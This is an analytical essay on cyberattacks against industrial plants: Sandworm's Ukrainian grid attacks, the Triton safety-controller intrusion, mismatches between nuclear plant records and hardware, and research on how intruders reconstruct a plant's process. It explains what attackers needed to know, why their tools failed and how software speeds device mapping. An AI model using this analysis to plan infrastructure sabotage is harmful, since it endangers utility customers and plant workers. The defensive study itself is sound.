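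None of this happened. According to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*, programming errors kept the relay tool from working. The attackers also tried to disrupt hundreds of the utility's control systems but reached fewer than they intended. Power was back in just over an hour, compared with up to six hours after the attack the year before.

The mistake in the relay tool was one of product knowledge or programming, because the relay was a commercial product with a publicly known weakness. A bench test on the same type of relay would probably have exposed the mistake, so the attackers either never tried the tool on a real relay or tried it in conditions that differed from those at the substation. The shortfall in the number of systems, by contrast, suggests a lack of site knowledge. Testing on a few devices in a laboratory cannot show how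 a program will perform across the hundreds of machines in a working utility, some of which will be switched off, replaced or set up differently.

ESET argued in 2017 that nobody was likely to have written and tested Industroyer without access to the targeted site's specialised equipment, and its *Industroyer2* (2022) treated the American indictment of military officers as confirmation. The indictment shows that the attackers had state backing, and a state can obtain such equipment, but it does not show that they tested everything. The breaker commands worked, but the relay tool is evidence that testing was incomplete. The simplest reading is that the attackers thoroughly rehearsed the part of the attack that resembled the previous year's, and rehearsed the new part poorly or not at all.

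The aim of causing damage is conjecture, though Slowik supports it with the order in which the tools were to run. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, lists the relay attack with the 2015 attacks on backup power supplies and converters as one of several extra disruptions, and does not single it out as an attempt at destruction. The timing also fits Slowik's account poorly. The attackers had set the erasing program to start two hours after the breaker commands, but the operators began restoring power within 30 minutes. If the published times are right, the staff had their supply back before they were due to lose their computers. The attackers may have misjudged how quickly a Ukrainian utility could switch to manual operation, which depends on the habits of its staff and would not appear in any configuration file. Or the trap may have been less carefully planned than the reconstruction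 suggests. One copy of the launcher was set to start three days after the blackout, so the attackers may have planned a second round.

Transmission systems have other safeguards, and Slowik says it is unclear what the effect would have been if the tool had worked. He estimates that the outage could have lasted months if equipment had burned out.

### April 2022: eight substations written into the malware

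Sandworm attacked the grid again in the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion, trying on 8 April 2022 to cut power from eight high-voltage substations belonging to a regional energy company. The company, Ukraine's computer emergency response team and ESET found and stopped the attack, apparently just before the malware sent its commands. The group had been in the company's network since at least 17 February. The *Precursor Analysis Report* (2023) by Idaho National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, counts 51 days between the two dates. Neither the laboratory nor ESET could establish how the intruders got in or how they moved from there to the control network.

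The new malware, which ESET and the Ukrainian team called Industroyer2, shared source code with its predecessor but used one protocol instead of four. The attackers had written the details of the eight substations into the program itself instead of a separate file. ESET notes that the attackers would have to rebuild it for every new victim, but doubts that this was a problem for a group that had used the malware family only twice in five years. The copy that ESET examined dated from 23 March, 16 days before the attack.

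Those built-in details show most clearly what the attackers had learned through reconnaissance. They had the network addresses of the devices at each substation and the values that identify each device's individual points. They also knew which program the company used in its daily operations on the chosen computer, since the malware was designed to shut that program down and keep it from restarting before contacting any substation. A separate worm, meant to erase the company's servers, carried a list of passwords that ESET believes the attackers had collected earlier.

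The commands were never sent, so it is unknown whether the attackers had the details right. ESET was still working out what the malware would have done to each device when it published its analysis, and Idaho National Laboratory's estimate that more than two million people could have lost power assumes that everything would have worked. The attackers may have hurt their chances by releasing their erasing programs on other computers 72 minutes before the breaker commands were due, since failing computers tend to make people look for a cause. Idaho National Laboratory also identified 122 signs that staff had a fair chance of noticing during the preceding seven weeks, so the long reconnaissance that gave the attackers knowledge also gave defenders time to find them.

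### October 2022: the vendor's own tools

Six months later the group succeeded with much simpler tools. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes an incident that Mandiant investigated. The intruders were in the victim's network by June 2022 and may have had access to its control-room software for up to three months. On 10 October they used a program that came with the software, and the victim had an unplanned power cut. The vendor no longer supported that version of the software, which had fewer restrictions on such use than newer ones.

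Security specialists call this "living off the land", meaning that attackers mostly use tools already installed at the target. As with the operators' screens in 2015, the installed software was already set up to communicate with the victim's substations, so the attackers did not have to write a program that could. They still had to know which commands to give it. Mandiant could not recover the file that probably held the commands, so how much the attackers knew about individual breakers, and where they learned it, is not public. Mandiant inferred from the power cut and the software's capabilities that the commands opened breakers.

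Less is known about the consequences of the 2022 attack than about those of the earlier ones. SC Media's *Ukraine's power grid targeted by Sandworm hackers last year* reports that the outage lasted less than a day. Mandiant does not say how many customers lost power. The outage coincided with the start of several days of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure, including in the victim's city, which would make it hard to separate the effect of the commands from that of the missiles. Two days later the group erased computers in the victim's office network but not the control-room system, although erasing that too would have helped remove traces of the intrusion. Proska and colleagues suspect this was due to poor coordination between teams.

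### How long the preparation took

Proska and colleagues estimate that the group may have developed the October attack on the control system in as little as two months. They counted from when the intruders may first have reached the control-room software to 23 September, the date on one of the attack files. They add that the group could probably prepare similar attacks on other vendors' products quickly.

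The two-month estimate is rough. The intruders may have already known the vendor's software from earlier work, in which case the estimate leaves out part of the learning. They may also have spent only a few days of the two months on the task, which would make the estimate too long. The file was ready nearly three weeks before the attack, so they may have been waiting for the missile strikes.

Comparing the four attacks by the calendar gives a less tidy picture than the idea of steadily quicker preparation.

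| Attack | Earliest known access to planned effect | Time in the control system | Power restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | more than six months | not established | within several hours |
| December 2016 | at least seven weeks, perhaps eleven months | 16 days | in just over an hour |
| April 2022 | at least 51 days | not established | no outage |
| October 2022 | more than three months | up to three months | in less than a day |

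The intruders spent longer in the victim's network before the October 2022 attack than they are known to have spent before the April 2022 attack, and in 2016 they needed barely two weeks in the control network. Most of these figures are minimums, because investigators date the first access by the oldest trace they find. Four cases measured this way are not enough to establish a trend in how long reconnaissance takes.

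The attackers built less for each attack over time. In 2015 they had replacement software for the converters and a plan for hijacking three different control rooms at once. In 2016 they had a framework with four protocol modules, a data-wiping module and the relay tool. Industroyer2 was a single program for a single protocol, and the October 2022 attack seems to have needed only a few short files. Proska and colleagues attribute the change partly to the pace of war. They also take it as a sign that the GRU cares most about the commands to the equipment in such operations, rather than the elaborate extras.

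Experience must account for some of the saving. By 2022 Sandworm had been inside Ukrainian power companies on and off for seven years, and E-ISAC and SANS had warned after the first blackout that the stolen information might be used in stronger attacks later. A newcomer would lack that knowledge. It is hard to say how much of what the group learned in 2015 still applied to a different company in 2022, but its familiarity with the protocols, the common products and the way Ukrainian utilities organise their control rooms would have carried over. It would still have had to learn the addresses of eight particular substations.

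### Opening breakers and breaking equipment

Power returned within a day after all three successful attacks, and within hours in the two best-documented cases. Breakers are made to open and close, so opening one leaves nothing to repair, and staff who have lost their screens can still close it by hand. Dragos noted in 2017 that manual operation also reverses the effect of Industroyer. The 2015 attackers understood this and put most of their extra effort into slowing the operators down. E-ISAC and SANS found nothing in the 2015 methods that was peculiar to Ukraine, but they expected the impact to differ between countries. A company without enough people to send to its substations would recover more slowly, and an outage spreads further from some points in a grid than from others.

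These attacks mostly used information that the control system needs to operate: which substations exist, which breakers they have, and how to address them. The attackers collected it in weeks or months, and in two of the cases they could let the installed software handle much of it. None of the accounts suggests that they had to model the flow of power.

Damaging a transformer would have required much more detailed knowledge of the site. The attackers would have needed to know which relays protected the transformer, whether other devices backed them up, how much current would flow when the staff closed the breakers, and how soon the staff would do it. Some of this is recorded in settings files, and some can be learned only from how the staff on shift work. The one attempt that may have aimed at damage failed because of a programming error before this knowledge would have mattered. It is therefore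 only weak evidence that a lack of site knowledge stopped the attackers, and no evidence that they had enough.

The 2015 attack complicates the contrast because it also broke equipment, in this case converters. The attackers needed only for the converters to be the right product and reachable over the network, and the same replacement software worked at many sites. The companies restored power on the day of the attack but were still running their networks under constraints when the US Department of Homeland Security reported on the incident two months later.

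## Triton in 2017: a safety system that shut the plant down

The attackers in Kyiv failed in their attack on the relays that protect a substation. In 2017 a different group targeted the equivalent equipment in an oil refinery, its safety system. The security firm FireEye named the malware Triton, Dragos called it TRISIS, and the US government called it HatMan in CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017). According to the security firm Midnight Blue (2018), it was the first publicly known malware for industrial safety controllers.

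US prosecutors have not named the refinery. According to Hart Energy, the British government said it was in Saudi Arabia, and earlier reports had identified it as Petro Rabigh, a refining and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea coast. Its safety system used Triconex controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric. The attackers tried to load their own code onto these controllers, which detected an inconsistency and stopped the plant.

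### The shutdown that looked like a broken part

On a Saturday in June 2017, a Triconex controller took part of the complex offline although everything seemed to be working normally. Schneider's specialists tested the controller on site and in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual, according to E&E News, an energy news service whose 2019 account draws on non-public documents and many anonymous sources. The plant restarted. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) called this a missed opportunity to stop the attack two months earlier.

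The specialists had some excuse, since they had one controller to examine and no public precedent for malware in such a device. Engineers also expect a safety controller to stop a plant needlessly now and then, because they prefer needless shutdowns to a controller that fails to act in an emergency. At Natanz, centrifuges already broke often, which similarly helped hide the damage Stuxnet caused.

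At 7:43 p.m. on Friday 4 August, six controllers failed together. Jack Rhysider, who interviewed several of the investigators for his podcast Darknet Diaries, reports that they guarded the plant's burners and its sulfur recovery unit, where a leak could release poisonous hydrogen sulfide. There is no published evidence that gas was about to escape, although E&E News describes the shutdown as a last effort to prevent a gas release and an explosion. E&E News also reports that the engineers on duty saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor, and FireEye traced the shutdown to a fault inside the controllers.

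This time the staff looked further and found in the logs that someone had sent changes to the controllers on a weekend evening when no work was scheduled. The attackers had chosen such hours because fewer people would be there to react, but the timing also made the changes suspicious. The staff traced the changes to a computer in the operations room that had an unauthorised remote connection.

Julian Gutmanis and Naser Aldossary, specialists in industrial incidents, arrived about two weeks after the shutdown. They first suspected an employee or a contractor, but then found a program disguised as one of Schneider's tools and traced the connection to someone outside the company. They copied the computer's contents before somebody deleted the program. Management had already decided to restart the plant, so Gutmanis and Aldossary were working in a running refinery without knowing whether its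 safety system could be trusted.

The complex was down for more than a week, longer than any of the Ukrainian blackouts. FireEye's subsidiary Mandiant took over the investigation, and FireEye published its first findings in December 2017.

### From first access to discovery

Accounts of when the attackers first got in differ by up to three years. Drawing on Mandiant's work for victims of the group, Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019) found in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that the attackers had spent almost a year in the company's networks before reaching the safety system's engineering workstation. The June shutdown must have come after they reached it, so they probably entered around mid-2016 or earlier.

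Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, told Rhysider that the group broke in during 2014, studied the safety system, left, and returned in 2017 with a purpose-built tool. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022) dates the hacking to May through September 2017, which may cover only the last phase.

Miller and colleagues found that some of the attackers' tools dated from 2014, but wrote that the group entered this victim's network several years later. Their date for the entry rests on evidence from the investigation, whereas Lee gave his in an interview and qualified part of it with "to the best of our knowledge". The attackers could still have entered earlier without leaving a trace.

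Miller and colleagues saw little of the activity they associate with espionage, such as capturing screens, browsing files or copying out large amounts of information. Most of the attackers' tools were for exploring the network, moving through it and keeping their access. The attackers also gained a foothold in the distributed control system, the plant's main controls, but did not use it to learn how the plant operated. Their long stay is therefore evidence that they were patient and hid carefully, but not that they understood the plant's process. If Lee is right about 2014, they may have learned more on that visit.

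### What the attackers knew about the controller

E&E News reports that the attackers had tailored the malware to the exact model and software version of the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh. The controllers communicate with the engineers' workstation through a protocol that Schneider had never documented, so the attackers had to work it out. Midnight Blue suggests that they compared it with a related protocol that Schneider had documented, and studied network traffic and Schneider's software. Early reports, including Midnight Blue's, said that the malware exploited no previously unknown flaw, but Schneider's investigators later described one.

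The attackers probably had a controller of their own. The Hacker News (2017) quotes FireEye's reasoning that they used the malware soon after reaching the safety system, "indicating that they had pre-built and tested the tool", and that testing would have required hardware and software that are not widely available. Rhysider also supposes that they practised on such controllers in a laboratory. Nobody has reported finding the test unit, so this rehearsal, like Stuxnet's, is an inference. It is easier to accept than Stuxnet's because the attackers needed only a commercial product rather than a secret cascade of centrifuges.

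The attackers also needed a few facts about the site. Midnight Blue found that they had specified the target controllers' addresses in advance, although the malware could search for controllers by itself. The attack also depended on the staff's habit of leaving the controllers' key switches in the wrong position. These switches normally prevent anyone from changing a controller's program, and staff had left six of them set wrong. According to Rhysider, the controllers were a ten-minute walk from the control room, and operators had been dismissing daily alerts about the keys.

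No manual or drawing would have recorded that habit. But the attackers could find out over the network which controllers would accept changes, even if they didn't know why. Without live access, they would have needed someone on the site to tell them.

### Why the failure was safe

Each Triconex controller has three main processors that run the same program independently. Each processor has its own connections to the plant's sensors and valves, and the three compare their data and programs at regular intervals. When one differs from the other two, the controller follows the majority and corrects the third, so it can keep protecting the plant after a single component fails.

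In August this comparison failed. ITPro's *TRITON malware threatens industrial machinery with physical damage* quotes FireEye's finding that the controllers began a safe shutdown when program code in the redundant processors "failed a validation check". A safety controller that cannot rely on its own program may not respond to a real emergency, so its designers made it stop the process. They accepted that a needless stop costs money because an unprotected refinery can kill people. The check does not have to recognise an attack, because it responds in the same way to malicious code and to a failing component.

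Fail-safe design therefore exposes an attacker's mistakes in a way that ordinary controls do not. An error inside a safety controller stopped a refinery and started an investigation. The 2016 relay tool also had programming errors, but they only kept it from working, and the operators could carry on without noticing.

The comparison between processors would have found no difference if the attackers' code had run identically on all three. US prosecutors allege that the malware was meant to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal. The design also makes it easier to simply interrupt production, because even a clumsy change can trigger a shutdown.

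### A software bug or ignorance of the plant

The failure could have had two causes. If the code contained an ordinary bug, more testing on any controller of the same model would have caught it, and the corrected code would work wherever that model and software version are in use. If the attackers misunderstood how Petro Rabigh had configured its controllers, they would also have to learn the configuration of the next plant.

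The published analyses point to a bug as the cause of the shutdown. FireEye's explanation involves a comparison that every controller of this type makes between its processors, whatever plant it protects. Prosecutors say that the malware caused a fault in the safety system, and E&E News reports that glitches in the code exposed the attackers. None of these accounts mentions a mislabelled valve, an unexpected sensor or a safety limit unknown to the attackers.

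They do not settle the matter completely, because none of them explains what in the code caused the processors to differ. The attackers had apparently tested the malware, and if it worked on their own controller, something at the refinery may have been different. For example, their controller might have been running a short test program, while those at Petro Rabigh ran the plant's full safety logic. A bug could appear only with the full logic running, in which case the attackers' failure to reproduce the site would be partly to blame.

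The attackers were also still changing the code during the attack. Miller and colleagues write that after reaching the safety workstation, the attackers spent most of their effort on "delivering and refining" the code. They caused one shutdown in June and a larger one in August, so they were in effect testing unfinished software on a working refinery. It is not public whether they knew they had caused the June shutdown. If they did, they either failed to find the bug in two months or wrongly believed they had fixed it.

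The attackers failed before they had to choose which valves to open or how far to let a pressure rise, so the shutdown shows little about whether a lack of plant knowledge would have stopped them later. Investigators recovered code that would have given the attackers lasting control over the safety controllers, but no code for causing damage.

Midnight Blue argues that this later step would have been hard. A refinery has protections besides its safety controllers, including alarms, blast protection, emergency procedures and parts designed to break before more important ones do. Midnight Blue is applying the view of Green and colleagues that an attacker must learn each plant from scratch. Ali Abbasi, one of those colleagues, analysed Triton with the firm. The argument is plausible but untested in this case, since the attackers never reached that step.

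### What they meant to do next

According to Rhysider, FireEye considered three possible aims. The attackers could have used the safety system to stop the plant and cost its owners money. They could have reprogrammed it so that the plant kept running in dangerous conditions, or used the main control system to create those conditions while the safety system failed to respond. The third would have required by far the most understanding of the plant's process.

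Mandiant assessed with moderate confidence that the attackers were "developing the capability to cause physical damage" and had shut the plant down by accident (quoted in The Washington Times, 2017). Midnight Blue points out that the attackers had reached both the control system and the safety system, and that they tried several times to load specific code when they could have switched the controllers off. This is good evidence that they were not just trying to shut the plant down, but it does not show that they had decided to cause an explosion.

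The attackers may have wanted only to keep the option in reserve. Miller and colleagues note that states sometimes install such malware for use in a future conflict, and E&E News cites sources who thought the attackers were waiting for the right moment. Some observers suggested that Petro Rabigh was a practice target. Lee rejected that idea and regarded the group as willing to kill. Marina Krotofil, who analysed the malware for FireEye and is another co-author of Green and colleagues' paper, wondered whether its programmers had understood what it was for.

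Nobody has explained why the attackers did not study the main control system, which they could reach. They may have planned to do so after taking over the safety controllers, or they may already have known enough. They may also never have intended to control the process.

### Other plants with the same controller

Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) described the malware as highly targeted and unlikely to pose an immediate threat to Schneider's other customers, and Schneider told them that the incident involved a single plant. Both assessments were reasonable for that copy of the malware, which was built for one model and one software version.

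But more than 11,000 installations worldwide use Triconex products. Gutmanis said his organisation had over 170 plants, a number of them with Schneider controllers, and had to check them after the attack. Somebody also uploaded the malware to VirusTotal, a public scanning service whose paying users can download files, so copies spread beyond the investigators. Midnight Blue concluded that a capable attacker could adapt the malware for another plant without having to decipher the protocol. Such an attacker would still have to learn how that plant works, but would start with most of the product knowledge.

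The group looked for other targets. Miller and colleagues reported in 2019 that it had entered a second critical facility, but they did not name the facility or say whether the group had reached a safety system there.

In March 2022 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry research institute in Moscow. E&E News' *U.S. indicts elite Russian hackers for energy blitz* reports that FireEye had linked the attack to the institute in 2018 and that the US Treasury sanctioned the institute in 2020. Prosecutors allege that between February and July 2018 Gladkikh and others researched similar US refineries owned by one American company and tried unsuccessfully to break into its computers. The department adds that defendants are presumed innocent. Lee, speaking before the indictment, thought private firms had blamed Russia more confidently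 than their evidence allowed.

The department did not explain in its announcement how the American refineries were similar. If they used the same safety controllers, the attackers could have reused their knowledge of the product. If they also refined oil in a similar way, some process knowledge might have carried over, though not knowledge of each plant's settings or staff habits. E&E News reported in 2019 that the group had since begun targeting industrial equipment suppliers, whose project files could describe several plants.

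## Nuclear stations that did not match their drawings

Stolen drawings and project files are useful to an attacker only if the plant still matches them. The best public evidence on this point comes from American nuclear power stations in the 1990s, although no attacker was involved. The owner of each reactor had to describe it in a final safety analysis report, keep the report up to date, and assess the safety of any change that departed from it. In early 1996, inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compared reactors at 70 sites with these reports.

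### Millstone

The comparison began with a complaint in August 1995, when a petitioner asked the NRC to act against the owner of the Millstone station in Waterford, Connecticut, over the handling of used fuel at Unit 1, one of its three reactors. In *Reactor Operation Inconsistent with the Updated Final Safety Analysis Report* (1996), a notice to all reactor owners, the NRC wrote that refuelling at Unit 1 might not have followed the safety analysis report. A team set up by the owner to find out why the report was inaccurate concluded that the same causes could have affected Units 2 and 3 and Haddam Neck, another Connecticut reactor in the same group, so the NRC extended its questions to them.

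Inspectors spent more than a year at Millstone. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997) proposed fines of $2.1 million and listed dozens of faults. When the owner rebuilt the racks in Unit 1's fuel pool in 1978 and 1988, the design included small holes in a return pipe to stop a siphon from forming, but the work instructions left them out, and nobody noticed until 1995. At Unit 3, staff had taped filters over fire dampers in 1984, and twelve years later nobody had worked out whether the dampers could still close in a fire. Unit 3's safety analysis report also listed two signals that would start an emergency pump automatically, but only one of them did. When staff discovered this, they deleted the second signal from the report and left the pump as it was, without a written safety evaluation.

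On 8 January 1995 an unrecorded pipe change caused Millstone Unit 2 to lose its service water system, which carries heat away from other equipment. At some unknown date, somebody had added a horizontal section to a vertical pipe that flushes the system's strainers. Leaking water collected there and froze during a long cold spell. The NRC found no record of a formal engineering review of the change, and an engineer working from the original design would have had no reason to expect ice in that pipe. The NRC concluded that none of the Millstone violations had actually affected public health or safety.

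The three reactors stayed shut while the owner made repairs and rebuilt its records. The commissioners approved the restart of Unit 3 in June 1998. Unit 1 never reopened, according to *Containment Design Flaw at DC Cook Nuclear Plant*, an article by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that campaigns on nuclear safety.

### How a plant and its records come apart

In May 1990 the owner of Unit 3 installed temporary wiring in the circuit that started some booster pumps, to solve a fire-protection problem. The pumps no longer started fully by themselves, so the owner added steps to the alarm procedures telling operators to start them by hand. A later revision dropped those steps. In May 1996 the temporary wiring was still in place, and the safety analysis report still described pumps that started automatically.

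Small repairs and adjustments have the same effect. By early 1991 the internal parts had been removed from valves in the air system that starts Unit 1's emergency diesel engine, but the official description still included them five years later. One of the system's two compressors also started at a different pressure from the documented one. Operating habits can have this effect too. A draft guideline from the reactor owners' trade association, which the NRC attached to its October 1996 letter to owners, listed "operator workarounds" among the things that can alter a plant's documented basis, along with running equipment in manual for long periods when the design calls for automatic control.

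Outside firms hold part of the record and may not hear about later changes. The owner calculated cooling in Unit 1's fuel pool with a contractor's model that left out recent piping changes and a temporary filter in the pool, and nobody had formally checked the model against measurements from the plant. New records can also be wrong. The owner had compiled packages of design information for engineers at Units 2 and 3 to rely on, but its staff only spot-checked them, did little of that checking in the plant itself, and did not update them when the design changed.

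In the NRC's figures, mistakes made at the start are cited more often than the gradual drift away from accurate drawings that these examples suggest. The NRC's *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, published in November 2000, analysed more than 3,100 event reports on design-basis issues that owners had filed between 1985 and 1997. The design basis is the set of functions that each part of a plant must perform and the limits that engineers chose for it. In the 1997 reports, owners cited errors in the original design in 70 per cent of cases and later modifications in only 14 per cent, though many reports gave more than one cause.

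An original design error also differs from a wrong drawing. A pump may be where the drawing shows it and still be too weak for its job. Someone who stole that drawing would know the plant's layout accurately but misjudge how the plant would behave in an emergency. The 3,100 reports are therefore not a count of inaccurate drawings.

### How large the gap was

*Final Safety Analysis Report Inspection Results and Planned Improvements* (Taylor, 1996), by the NRC's then executive director, comes closer to such a count. It covers inspections between 25 January and 26 April 1996. Inspectors checked selected parts of each plant's safety analysis report against the plant and its procedures. They recorded 219 discrepancies and found at least one at more than 85 per cent of the plants. The discrepancies fell into three nearly equal groups: plant features that differed from the described design, procedures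 that differed from the report, and editorial or administrative errors.

Taylor rated about 85 per cent of the 219 discrepancies as minor and expected that about 20 might require changes to a plant. Seven carried some potential risk, mainly because a single cause could have disabled both a safety system and its backup. In one serious case, workers had installed ventilation dampers backwards, and the error went uncorrected for about four years.

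Taylor's figures probably understate the number of errors. The inspectors sampled each report for three months, and a third of the inspections found nothing. One owner that searched its own report thoroughly found several hundred minor discrepancies. Taylor also noted that the safety analysis report contains only a small part of a plant's design information. Deeper inspections at Millstone and Haddam Neck found much more serious faults in calculations and modifications.

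NRC inspectors found in the 1980s that owners were modifying plants without understanding their design basis. In 1993 the NRC proposed asking all owners about their records, but dropped the idea after nearly every commenter called it unnecessary. It also cut back the team inspections that focused on design. After Millstone, it sent the questions anyway. The NRC's *Request for Information Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.54(f) Regarding Adequacy and Availability* (1996), dated 9 October, gave every owner 120 days to explain, under oath, why it believed its plants matched their design.

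The answers led to about 70 further inspections by August 1999, including detailed design inspections at 21 sites. Travers (2000), in *Completion of Staff Followup Activities Related to Adequacy and Availability*, reported that the inspected systems could generally perform their functions, although inspectors found a substantial number of departures from the design basis and a few serious failures. The worst was at the D. C. Cook station in Michigan, where controls over design and testing had broken down throughout.

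The number of discrepancies reported to the NRC depended heavily on how closely plants were inspected. Owners reported 155 design-basis issues in 1985 and 563 in 1997, and NRC analysts found that the jumps coincided with new inspection programmes. Twenty plants reported none in 1997, but 13 of those had received less than the median amount of engineering inspection, so they may have had discrepancies that nobody found.

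Checking a nuclear station thoroughly takes a great deal of work. Before Unit 3 at Millstone could restart, its owner reviewed 88 systems, and an NRC-approved engineering company then checked the result. Callan (1998), in *Remaining Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 3*, put the second check at about 160,000 hours of engineering work, or roughly 80 years for one person, though it covered only 15 of the systems in full detail. It found 18 departures from the design or licence and 580 lesser errors, including an unstated number of mismatches between drawings and plant, but none that would have stopped a safety system from working.

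All these figures are more than 25 years old and come from one industry, so they cannot be used to estimate the error rate at a modern refinery or waterworks. Reports from American reactors after 2000 would not show whether nuclear records improved, because the NRC was narrowing its definition of design information and its reporting rules. Travers expected fewer findings partly because of these changes.

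Other industries have rules and advice but seldom such detailed inspection. The US rule on process safety, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires owners of plants with large amounts of hazardous chemicals to keep written information, including piping and instrument diagrams, and to revise it when a change makes it wrong. In 2025 CISA published guidance on inventories of OT equipment, and the NCSC published its guidance on a definitive record. The agencies probably would not have published this advice if most owners already had good records, but it does not measure how poor the records are. Surveys by companies that sell inventory software need more caution, because those companies profit when owners believe the problem is large.

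Nuclear stations had strict rules, resident inspectors and large engineering staffs, and their drawings still accumulated errors. Plants with less supervision probably have more. In newer plants, much of the logic is in software, so engineers can copy the current program from a controller instead of trusting a wiring drawing.

### Whether bad records protect a plant

Wrong records can mislead an attacker about details that matter for physical damage. In its 1996 letter, the NRC noted that some protective relays at Unit 3 did not have the settings given in the design information. Anyone planning an attack like the one Slowik reconstructed from Kyiv must predict what each relay will do, and predictions based on Unit 3's design documents would have been wrong for some relays. At Haddam Neck, engineers had to take measurements in the plant to determine whether the station's batteries were large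 enough, so an attacker could not have found the answer in a stolen calculation.

But a plant that differs from its records is not necessarily harder to damage. Several of the faults at Millstone left the reactors less protected than the documents described. Tests in March 1996 showed that some of the valves meant to seal Unit 3's containment, the strong building around the reactor, could hold back only a fraction of the pressure that an accident might produce. An attacker who trusted the records would have overestimated the safeguards. Bad records therefore make the result of an attack less predictable, which would matter to attackers like those behind Stuxnet, who wanted a controlled and hidden effect, but much less to attackers who would accept any disruption.

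Much of the information attackers have used is also unlikely to be wrong. The Ukrainian attacks relied on breaker addresses, which the control room needs to operate its own substations, so somebody would soon correct any errors. Many of the Millstone errors lasted for years because they concerned equipment that runs only in an emergency.

Operators depend on the same records, especially when something has gone wrong. In a 1992 policy statement, the NRC argued that owners must document the design basis because staff may have to judge quickly, during an event, whether equipment can still do its job. In the mid-1990s, Unit 3's records could have misled an operator in an emergency. Its booster pumps did not start fully by themselves, but the safety analysis report described them as automatic, and the alarm procedure no longer mentioned starting them by hand.

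Unrecorded changes also make intrusions harder to detect. At Petro Rabigh, staff recognised the intruders' changes to the safety controllers partly because no work was scheduled that evening. In a plant where engineers often make changes without recording them, an intruder's change looks like another of theirs. Recovery is harder too, because restoring a controller from its last saved program removes any later adjustments that engineers did not save, along with the intruder's changes.

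Inaccurate drawings hinder an outside attacker more than the plant's operators. Experienced operators know many of the differences between the plant and its drawings and can walk over to a pipe and look at it, while an outsider can do neither. This advantage shrinks when those operators retire or are off duty during an attack. The owner can write down what they know, which gives up some secrecy but lets a new shift run and repair the plant.

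An intruder inside the control network can also do without some of the drawings, because the controllers hold the program and settings actually in use, and live readings may reveal something of the process. But no controller at Millstone would have shown the filters taped over the dampers, the parts missing from the valves or the extra length of pipe that froze. Those faults would have been hidden from a network intruder, and from anyone in the control room who had not seen the equipment or heard about it from a colleague.

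## Learning a process from its own data: simulated and laboratory plants

An intruder inside a control network can copy the controllers' programs, read the historian and record the traffic between devices. Researchers have studied how much of a plant they could reconstruct from this material, mostly using small test installations and simulations because they cannot try out attacks on a working plant. Their results seem to conflict, largely because each group made different assumptions about what the attacker already knew and defined success differently.

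### Why one source is not enough

Green and colleagues used an installation with two water tanks, a controller, an operators' panel, an RTU that reported to a remote centre, and a historian. They set out to flood the second tank without the operators noticing, and worked out what an attacker would first need to know. They drew on six kinds of source: the controller's program, the configuration of the operators' screens, the configuration of the historian, recorded network traffic, the piping and instrumentation diagram, and documents such as operating procedures and manufacturers' data sheets.

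Each source had gaps that another could fill. Network traffic shows which devices exchange values and how the values change, but someone has to work out which sensor or pump each value belongs to. The historian's files had readable names, but only for the points someone had chosen to record. The diagram included mechanical parts that the controller's program often omits. On the test installation these were check valves, which let water through in only one direction, so an attacker with only the program could have planned a flow that the valves would block.

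The diagram also showed an extra level sensor on the first tank, wired directly to the RTU. Engineers add such sensors as backups, or because two devices cannot exchange data. The remote operators could have inferred from a falling level in the first tank that the second was filling, whatever the local panel displayed. An attacker who had studied only the main controller would have missed that sensor.

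The installation's small size made some of the work easier. Only one sensor of its type was connected to the controller, so the researchers could identify it as soon as they saw a value changing. This would not work in a plant with hundreds of sensors. An attacker needs several sources only to cause a hidden, controlled effect. The researchers accept that an attacker without detailed knowledge could still cause "obvious, noticeable, immediately detectable disruption".

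Two years earlier, in *Rocking the pocket book*, Krotofil, Isakov and colleagues (2015) had used something closer to a full-sized plant, a detailed simulation of a factory that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of glues and paints. The hypothetical attacker wanted to cause lasting financial loss that the owner would not blame on an intrusion. The paper divides the attack into five stages: getting access, discovering how the plant works, learning to control it, causing the damage, and covering it up.

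They rated discovery, in which the attacker reconstructs the plant's layout and how it works, as the most difficult and time-consuming stage, though this is their general judgment and not a timed result. They argue that textbooks cover the chemistry but not how a particular plant is built. Ten chemical engineers asked to build a talcum powder plant might build ten different processes, each with different pumps and valves, which would change the pipes and tanks, and in turn the control loops. Attackers who skip this stage and overheat a tank will probably only trigger the emergency shutdown and the pressure relief valves.

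The control stage also requires some knowledge that documents do not supply. An attacker has to know the side effects of each action, such as the pressure that builds up in a pipe when a pump further along stops. Some effects depend on timings that no diagram contains, such as how long a disturbance takes to travel down a particular pipe. The attacker can measure these timings only on the running plant, where staff have a good chance of noticing. Krotofil and her co-authors expect attackers to return to earlier stages repeatedly and never to have perfect knowledge.

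Experience running a plant is also different from knowing how to harm it. When somebody asked a group of engineers how they would attack a cookie factory, they all suggested some version of adding too much salt.

### Software that shortens the search

Researchers have had some success in automating the slow work of matching controller addresses to physical devices. McLaughlin and McDaniel (2012), in *SABOT*, tested a tool that needs no labels, unlike the Stuxnet routine that read the engineers' names for valves. The attacker describes how the plant behaves, and the tool looks for addresses in the controller's program that behave the same way. In their example, a tank mixes two ingredients. Pressing a start button opens the first ingredient's valve, which closes when the tank is half full. If only one pair of addresses in the program is related in this way, they must belong to the button and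 the valve.

McLaughlin and McDaniel tried the tool on five control systems. Given a complete and correct description, it matched the devices in all five. When the program had features that the description left out, the tool still succeeded with four of the five in most cases. Every analysis took less than two minutes.

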